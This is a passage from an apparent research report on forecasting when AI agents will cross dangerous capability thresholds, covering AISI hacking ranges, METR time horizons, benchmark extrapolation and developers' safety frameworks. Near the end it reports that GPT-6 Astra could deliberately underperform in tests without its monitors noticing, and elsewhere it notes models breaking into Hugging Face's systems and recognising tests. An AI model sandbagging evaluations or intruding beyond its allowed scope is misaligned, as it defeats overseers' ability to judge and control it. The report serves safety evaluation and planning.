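This is the most abrupt change in AISI's results. Even allowing for chance, 11 successes in 11 runs imply a success rate of at least 76%. AISI had spent five months building the range, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying a model solved it "the first time we used it". Because the range had no planted route, there was no fixed sequence of steps to count, so the range itself could not give the kind of early signal that The Last Ones did.

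A setup error makes the size of the jump harder to judge. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a badly configured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. Success rates might have been lower if the models had begun from the intended starting point. But AISI describes the results as a minimum, because better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

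### What warning the step counts gave

GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps on The Last Ones, and AISI judged that it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview, released in April, averaged 22. The averages showed models getting steadily further into the network while the number of completions stayed at zero.

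The averages were much less useful for predicting the date of the first completion. A straight line through the first two points, rising 5 steps every three months, would reach 32 in about December 2026. Under the equal-step model, Opus 4.6 already had a 14% to 22% chance of finishing in each run. The first completion came two months after Opus 4.6, far earlier than the straight line suggested and somewhat later than the equal-step model did. On this range, an average of half the steps was already a late warning, and an evaluator who waited for an average of 25 or 30 would have had no warning before the first completion.

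This evidence comes from a single range, and a bottleneck could have delayed completion by many months. Still, an evaluator choosing between the two ways of reading a step count would do better to assume equal steps when a surprise would be very harmful. Judging by the data so far, a wrong prediction will more often be too early than too late.

AISI also warns that completing these ranges is not the same as breaking into a well-defended company. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack. AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

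The risk of detection would compound across steps, as the risk of failure does. If defenders had a 3% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, the attacker would get through unnoticed 38% of the time, and a completion rate of 60% would fall to 23%. An agent that learned to halve its chance of detection at each step would raise the rate to 37%, so completion against active defenders could also arrive suddenly.

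## Forecasting when a later model will succeed

A step count can rise for months before the first completion and still give a poor idea of the date. Forecasting the date takes four steps:

1. Choose a measure that changes from model to model while the success rate on the target task is still zero.
2. Fit it to a series of past models, usually against release date or training compute.
3. Extend the fitted line to the value at which the target task should become possible.
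4. Repeat the procedure with the most recent models left out, and check how well it would have predicted them.

The third step is usually the weakest, because nobody has yet observed how the measure relates to success on the target task. Researchers have mostly tried three measures: the length of the tasks that models complete, a general capability score, and a current model's performance after further improvement.

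### How evaluators fit a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which requires knowing the time a human takes to complete each task. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses estimates for the remaining tasks.

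In March 2026, METR (2026) set out the statistics behind the current version. A model attempts each of about 230 tasks, typically eight times, and METR assumes that its success rate falls with task length as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR looks for the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks that have many close relatives in the set. Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives

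80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour, so β was about 0.6. The fitted curve gives a success rate of about 40% on 24-hour tasks.

A few odd failures can distort this curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than the choice of curve, often changing estimates by a factor of two in either direction.

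If the estimated horizon is off by a factor of two, the predicted date shifts by one doubling time. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. This range spans 3.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at the fastest rate METR had measured. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

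### How fast horizons double

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR fits an exponential trend because it matched the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the new tasks lowered the estimate for GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's by 55%. So changing the tasks alone can shorten the estimated doubling time by about 20%. The enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

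AISI applies the same method to hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate and a fixed token budget. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

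The last column of the table is calculated from the doubling times.

| Series | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software and research, 50% | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, software and research, 50% | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, software and research, 50% | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| AISI, hacking, 80% | November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times |
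| AISI, hacking, 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Depending on the starting year, METR's figures imply horizons from 3.6 to 17 times longer after one year. The data don't show which past period best predicts the next one.

AISI checked its trend by leaving out one model at a time and fitting the rest. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend didn't depend on any single model. This check doesn't test whether the trend will continue, and the next two models fell well outside it.

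The test set also had few tasks left that were hard enough for these models. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six in every run, and GPT-5.5 solved five in every run. When a model almost never fails, the data put no upper limit on its time horizon. METR has the same difficulty and calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

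### From a doubling time to a range of dates

Suppose an evaluator in January 2026 wanted to know when a model would complete half of all software tasks that take a person 40 hours. The best horizon in METR's January data was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. The number of doublings still needed is

log₂(2,400 minutes ÷ 320 minutes) = 2.9

At 89 days per doubling, that takes 259 days, so the forecast is August 2026. At 131 days per doubling, the forecast is December 2026. The table also includes METR's 95% intervals for the starting horizon (170 to 729 minutes) and for the doubling time since 2023 (107 to 161 days).

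| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 729 minutes | 89 days | 1.7 | April 2026 |
| 320 minutes | 89 days | 2.9 | August 2026 |
| 320 minutes | 131 days | 2.9 | December 2026 |
| 170 minutes | 161 days | 3.8 | August 2027 |

The human time for a single task is also uncertain. METR found that 80% of its staff's estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, so a task estimated at 40 hours might take 10 or 160, which is two doublings either way. If this error is independent of the error in the starting horizon, combining them gives an 80% range from about February 2026 on the faster trend to September 2027 on the slower one. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the target task's human time.

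In November 2026, METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new evaluations of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks about a work week long. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, between the two central dates. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and METR had changed its tasks again in between.

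The forecast is also for a 50% chance of success. If β stays near 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, so reaching an 80% chance of success on 40-hour tasks takes another 3.3 doublings, or 10 to 14 months.

Even with a correct time horizon, we can't predict when a model will complete a given task, because an agent's repeated runs at one task mostly all succeed or all fail. METR found that GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, so a model with a 40-hour horizon would probably never complete many 40-hour tasks.

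The same arithmetic gives a poor forecast for AISI's 20-hour attack on a corporate network. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's hacking tasks. Reaching 20 hours takes 6.2 doublings. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend line, the leave-one-out range of doubling times, 4.1 to 5.0 months, puts 80% success between November 2027 and May 2028. Yet by May 2026 a model had completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, which is below 80% but much closer to it than the forecast implied.

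The error came partly from faster progress and partly from a mismatch between the tests. AISI allowed 40 times as many tokens on the range as on the tasks used to estimate the horizon, and the range also tests long-term planning. An evaluator forecasting success on a target task should measure the trend with the same token budget and scaffold as the target task. The forecast dates varied little when single models were left out, but that check only measures how much the forecast depends on any one model, so it could not reveal the problem.

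### Predicting scores through a general measure

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores from information that is public for nearly every model. Two predict the score directly from the release date or training compute. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from either the release date or training compute, then use an S-shaped curve to predict the score from that measure.

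They used two general measures. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is a combination of benchmark scores, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as a single number can. In earlier work by Ruan and colleagues, PC-1 accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores.

To test the methods on past data, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method on the oldest group to predict the second, on the oldest two to predict the third, and on the oldest three to predict the fourth. The table shows the typical error for the best models of each period, averaged over six benchmarks.

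| General measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Using a general measure as an intermediate step reduced the error of forecasts from release date by about a quarter to a third. But few models were on the frontier in each period, and some test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate a forecast a year ahead would be. The six benchmarks also consisted of ordinary questions and instructions, not agent tasks.

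In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used models' release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks. They made a low forecast for agents with a simple scaffold and a high one for agents with the best published scaffolds. For January 2026, the low and high forecasts were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and 55% and 66% on Cybench.

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was slightly too high. The best published scores at the start of 2026 were a little over 80%, including the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. We can't use those scores to check the low forecast, which assumes a plain scaffold with a limit of 50 messages.

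The Cybench forecast was much too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved all 35 of the tasks Anthropic ran. Even if it had failed the other five, it would have solved 87.5% of the full set. The comparison is inexact because some tasks may have taken it several attempts. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, since most of the models they used were built before models were trained to reason at length before answering. They also noted that few people had yet worked on getting good results on Cybench.

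They expected agents to match human experts around December 2026 on their third benchmark, RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research. The 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to help anyone decide when to prepare safeguards.

A more basic limitation of this approach is that the S-shaped curve needs some scores above zero to show where it begins to rise. A benchmark usually has some easy tasks that provide them, but a task that no agent completes has none. Pimpale and colleagues also cite a study in which Owen could predict average performance over many tasks but not performance on individual ones.

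### Improving a current model to foresee its successor

Another way to forecast a later model's success is to give today's model some of the ability its successor may have. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. They wanted to predict when models would start to do better than chance on a task where no current model does.

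They describe a model's general ability by its pretraining loss L, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. Their formula for the task score is

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at the guessing level B until the loss falls below E, then rises in a straight line with slope A. Fine-tuning makes the rise begin earlier, in weaker models, and more examples move it further. Snell and colleagues found that with D examples the rise begins at

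E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They fit k, α and C to models fine-tuned on different numbers of examples. They then reduce D to the few examples a user would put in a prompt, to predict when models will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to saved versions of a small model with 3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks (general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar), the predicted starting point was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the more capable versions from the fit to see how far ahead the method works.

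| Benchmark | How much more training compute the first successful model needed |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 times |

Most predictions made with weaker models than these failed, some by a wide margin. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, the warning would come 8 to 19 months ahead, or less if better training methods also improve the models.

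Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems that Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost never solved. They predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion, so they could not check this. They suspect that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Nobody seems to have tested the method on long agent tasks. The method also needs versions of the model saved during training, which usually only the developer has.

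Enhancing a current model after training can also help forecast whether a later model will succeed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a review of 16 ways to do this, such as fine-tuning or picking the best of several answers. They generally used less than 1% of the original training compute and helped about as much as training with five times the compute would have. If an enhanced model completes the target task, a successor trained with five times the compute may well do so without the enhancement. Failure is much weaker evidence about what the successor will be able to do, because users will enhance the successor too.

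Giving the current model more tokens is a less accurate way to predict how a later model will perform, because a larger budget can't give the current model a skill it lacks. McFadyen and colleagues compared three successive models from each of two developers, using the same scaffold, prompts and budgets. METR quotes them as finding that the newer models improved mainly because they could do more kinds of tasks and did them more reliably, and less because they used tokens more efficiently.

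### How past forecasts fared

Most of the forecasts that can now be checked predicted slower progress than occurred. At a doubling time of seven months, METR's time horizons would have grown about 2.4 times in the nine months after Kwa and colleagues published their trend. They grew about six times, according to a note on the method's limitations by METR (2026). In the same note, one of the trend paper's main authors warns that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are.

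Some forecasts were outdated within months. *Think Fast*, a study with data up to April 2026, measured time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* later put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks. Early in 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. The latest doubling time Faisal reports, 3.6 months, still amounts to about tenfold growth a year.

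Experts surveyed about AI have also underestimated how fast it would progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with strong track records gave 2.3%. Systems from two companies reached gold-medal level in July 2025. In the institute's 2025 study of biological risk, most experts did not expect language models to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 appears to have done so by April 2025.

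Forecasts of real work may instead be too optimistic. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a task AI can complete in practice. His main evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart predicts. METR's November update points to a similar gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

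Forecasts can be too late or too early, since a model may improve quickly on tasks where a program can check its work and slowly on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. A program can check most hacking tasks. For tasks that can be checked this way, an evaluator should take seriously the record of forecasts that were too late, and plan for a date earlier than the central estimate. Laboratory work gives slower and less certain feedback, so a forecast for it based on software tasks is unreliable and could be too early or too late.

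### Whether partial progress improves the forecast

No published study seems to show that partial progress on a failed task predicts a later model's success better than release date or general benchmark scores do. Pimpale and colleagues didn't use partial progress as a predictor. Time horizons don't use it either, because METR scores every run as a pass or a fail.

METR describes a version of the horizon that keeps partial scores. For a task with a continuous score, the horizon is the time a person would need to match the agent's score. If a person reaches that score three hours into an eight-hour task, the agent's horizon on the task is three hours, whereas pass/fail scoring would record only a failure. METR calls this version much more statistically efficient than pass/fail scoring, so it should need fewer tasks for the same precision. That would improve the measurement, but it doesn't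 show that the forecast would improve.

*how to game the metr plot* argues that horizons may contain little information beyond a model's average score on the same tasks. It also notes that METR's earlier data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where most of the progress of 2025 occurred.

METR's public tasks show why a good predictor for individual tasks would be valuable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate below 100% on six of them, and its successor, Opus 4.6, attempted the same six.

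| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge which of several options does worse | 0% | 0% |
| Find a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Write a fast program that runs a language model on coding problems | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a larger model | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a damaged model | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 almost always completed every task that Opus 4.5 sometimes completed. The three tasks that Opus 4.5 never completed had three different outcomes with Opus 4.6, and their success rates, all zero, could not have predicted which would change. Partial scores might have distinguished these three tasks, but six tasks are too few to prove anything.

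To test properly whether partial progress improves forecasts, an evaluator would record how far one model got on many tasks it always failed. The evaluator would then predict which of those tasks a later model completes, first from release dates and general scores alone and then with partial progress added. METR already checks its curves by fitting them without one family of similar tasks and predicting the results for that family, and an evaluator could use the same check here. If adding partial progress didn't reduce the error on the families left out, there would be no reason to prefer step counts to a general benchmark when forecasting a date.

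## Deciding whether a capability threshold is near

Forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold span many months, and safeguards take time to build, so a developer has to decide whether to start building them before the date is clear. One solution is to choose in advance a test result that will trigger preparations. Developers set out such plans in frontier safety policies, an idea METR introduced in 2023. Twelve companies have published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

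### Google's alert thresholds

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cyberattack level, for example, when it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced early warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching such a level, and planned to run them often enough to notice before the model reaches it.

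Under the current version, from April 2026, Google also sets alert thresholds, which should flag that a model may reach a critical level before Google's next full assessment. A threshold need not be a test score, because Google may also draw on expert judgement and other information. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the threshold.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. This makes sense when a test turns out to be easier than expected. But it also lets Google relax its standard after a model has reached the threshold, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened. Under the more drastic 2024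 version, if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further development or deployment, or add measures such as more precise tests.

The April version also adds Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less severe risks and so give an earlier warning. One of these levels applies when a model is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

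In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* assessed a new model against both kinds of level. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the summary of these assessments cannot rule out that the model has reached various thresholds. The model also recognises tests much more often, and it is unclear how this affects its results.

Critics object that developers keep too much discretion. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but notes that Google still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's policy scored highest at 34%. Many policies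 used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development. Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies.

Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. They also want developers to specify safeguards in advance. A margin gives developers an early alert, but the alert is of little use if they don't know which safeguards to build. Google applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, but it may wait until the model gets there to choose the specific ones.

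### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds for each type of risk, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds", scores on individual tests that help it judge whether a model has reached one of these levels. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for biology, where the Critical level concerns experts who want to create a new pathogen. For three of the tests, the table shows the better result from either Astra or a companion model that doesn't refuse such requests.

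| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict which variants of a virus shell will package properly | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predict how mutations change a human protein's function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Rank how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Astra is closest to the threshold on the virus-shell test, but it scored no better there than its predecessor. It is further from the threshold on the protein test, but it closed a third of the gap its predecessor had left. If that pace continued, a model two generations after Astra would reach the protein threshold, while the virus-shell score might not have changed. A score just below a threshold is therefore weak evidence that a model will soon cross it, unless scores have also been rising.

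The thresholds are uncertain. OpenAI calls them preliminary and difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It has nevertheless begun preparing for a model at the Critical level in biology. It is developing four detailed threat scenarios and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to choose tests and possible safeguards.

### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

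In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from a warning to a decision in less than a month. A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of complete cyberattack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

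On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the day before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for a final judgement, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules. It had taken a similar approach in June 2025, when it announced stronger safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology.

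On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

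Astra was far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at the High level. The table shows results OpenAI published with the release, two of them from the outside tester Irregular.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit software resembling OpenAI's own systems (22 targets) | 1 | 10 |
| Attack real software and hardware (Irregular, 226 challenges) | 34 | 86 |
| Complete long attack scenarios at least once (Irregular, 10 challenges) | 6 | 9 |
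| Work out how programs function without their source code, in four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that the model had memorized some of the flaws during training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used another that it recalled by name. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these as well, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

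The most direct evidence came from experts who gave Astra a goal and then only supervised it. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser, but that copy lacked some standard protections. It needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. Astra also found a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The published evidence that Astra can break into "many" well-protected systems is therefore incomplete, and OpenAI had to use judgement rather than rely on a score.

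The decision was probably still right, because a successful attack shows that a model has an ability, while a failure may only mean that the test did not bring it out. OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular kept its tests off the public internet.

The case is less useful for estimating how much delay an early warning causes. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because of that incident, and held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August. We can't tell how much it would have delayed training because of Astra's test results alone.

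### How large a safety margin should be

How far below the capability threshold an alert threshold should be depends on how fast models improve and how much time the developer needs. In the worst case, a model narrowly misses the alert threshold at one test. The developer notices the problem only at the next test, and then has to build the safeguards. If time horizons measure the capability, this gives

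alert threshold = critical horizon ÷ (E × 2^((T + B) ÷ D))

where T is the number of months between tests, B is the number of months needed to build safeguards, and D is the doubling time in months. E is the factor by which better elicitation could lengthen the measured horizon.

Suppose a developer considers a horizon of 40 hours critical. It tests every six months, needs three months to build safeguards, and thinks skilled users could double the horizon it measures. The table uses two of AISI's estimates of how fast horizons double on hacking tasks.

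| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the six months between tests | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Growth including three months to build safeguards | 2.2 times | 3.8 times |
| Margin including weak elicitation | 4.4 times | 7.5 times |
| Alert threshold | 9.2 hours | 5.3 hours |

Taken literally, Google's definition of an alert threshold allows only for the time between tests. A model that falls just below such a threshold could be just short of the critical level at the next test, leaving no time to build safeguards.

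The allowance for elicitation may need to be much larger than a factor of two. On AISI's hacking tasks, a bigger token budget alone lengthened the horizon about sevenfold. An allowance that large would lower the alert threshold on the faster trend to 1.5 hours. How much to allow also depends on who might use the capability. Google wants its tests to be conservative because it expects that others may put far more effort into getting dangerous results out of a model than its evaluators do. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to put in significantly more effort than it does.

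Measurement error can be larger than any of these allowances. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate. To allow for this much error as well, a developer with equally imprecise tests would have to lower the alert threshold from 5.3 hours to about one hour. Current frontier models passed that point long ago, so the alert would always be on.

Testing more often is a better way to shrink the margin. Testing every three months raises the alert threshold on the faster trend from 5.3 to 8.3 hours, with no loss of safety. But the formula assumes steady growth, and a single new model can use up the whole margin, so developers also need to test models before training ends.

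### Which way each method errs

A margin also has to allow for whether a measurement tends to be too high or too low. The table summarises the errors described in earlier sections.

| Method | Usual error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few full runs | Agent looks less capable | Rare successes don't appear, and small budgets cut off long runs |
| Upper bound from failed runs | Agent looks more capable | The bound stays well above zero without a very large number of runs |
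| Partial-progress score, read as closeness | Agent looks more capable | Easy steps earn much of the credit |
| Product of stage success rates | Agent usually looks less capable | The product leaves out unplanned routes, though clean starting states push it up |
| Success with a written hint | Agent looks more capable | The hint does part of the work |
| Expert best-of-N | Agent looks much less capable | Every trivial step lowers the estimate |
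| Expert Completion Ratio | Agent looks less capable on long tasks | The method ignores recovery from mistakes |
| Probability of a golden solution | Agent looks far less capable | Only one wording of one solution counts |
| The agent's own estimate of success | Agent looks more capable | Agents are overconfident |
| Extrapolated time horizon | Predicted date has mostly been too late | Progress sped up |

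Underestimates matter most when a developer wants to rule out a capability, because a lower bound on an agent's ability can show that the agent is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Suppose a developer treats an attack as out of reach if the agent succeeds in less than 1% of runs. In the earlier example of an overlooked shortcut, the stage success rates multiply to 0.25%, but the true rate is 1.25%, so the developer would wrongly rule the attack out. At $10 per run, an attacker would pay about $800 per success, not the $4,000 implied by the estimate. An overestimate would have led the developer to build safeguards too early, which costs money but is easier to undo.

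An upper bound from failed runs avoids this problem only if the agent was trying. OpenAI found that Astra, when researchers pushed it to, could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. Repeated failures are therefore weaker evidence that an agent lacks a capability, though the finding doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

### The cost of false alarms

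False alarms do harm too, even though a developer could avoid missing anything by treating every model as if it were about to cross a threshold. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Delaying a model's release also keeps it from defenders who could use it to find flaws before attackers do. If most alarms turn out to be false, staff may stop taking them seriously.

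The next table compares two alert thresholds using invented numbers. In 100 assessments, ten models will reach the capability threshold before the next test. The sensitive alert flags 95% of these and 30% of the others, while the strict alert flags 70% of these and 5% of the others. Each missed case costs $500 million in harm that preparation would have prevented.

| | Sensitive alert | Strict alert |
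|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 9.5 | 7 |
| False alarms | 27 | 4.5 |
| Missed cases | 0.5 | 3 |
| Total cost if responding to an alarm costs $20 million | $980 million | $1,730 million |
| Total cost if responding to an alarm costs $200 million | $7,550 million | $3,800 million |

Only about a quarter of the sensitive alarms are correct, but the sensitive alert is still the better choice if the response causes little disruption. The strict alert is better if the response is very disruptive. A developer can get some of the benefits of both by responding in stages. A sensitive alert could trigger more testing and work on safeguards, and stronger evidence could then trigger more disruptive steps such as delaying a release.

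### From test tasks to real harm

Even a perfect measurement of a test task wouldn't show how much harm the agent could help cause. In OpenAI's coronavirus test, the model predicts how existing viruses behave and doesn't design new ones, and the laboratory data come from modified viruses that can't reproduce. A high score would show that the model has some of the understanding a dangerous project needs, but a person would still have to do the design and laboratory work. AISI's hacking ranges lack the active defenders that a real attacker might face.

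Leaving defenders out of a test makes it easier than a real attack, but leaving out a human partner can make it harder, because a skilled person might get the agent past the step where it always fails.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to bridge the gap by estimating the harm itself. They object that developers' thresholds measure only capability, which is a source of risk, and leave out who would attack, whom, and how. Their method has six steps:

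1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI adds, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each number.
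6. Combine the estimates by simulation, which gives a range of possible harm.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, twenty criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year. An attack has four stages, with success rates of 50%, 40%, 20% and 50%, so 2% of attacks succeed. At $10 million per successful attack, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If an AI agent raises the second stage's success rate from 40% to 80%, the expected damage doubles to $40 million. If it also lets each group make ten times as many attempts, the expected damage reaches $400 million with no further change in the success rates.

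A test of the second stage alone would detect only the first of these changes. An agent that improves a stage attackers already pass nearly every time adds almost no risk, even if its score is high. A developer can use a model like this to help decide which tests need an alert threshold, even without trusting the dollar figures.

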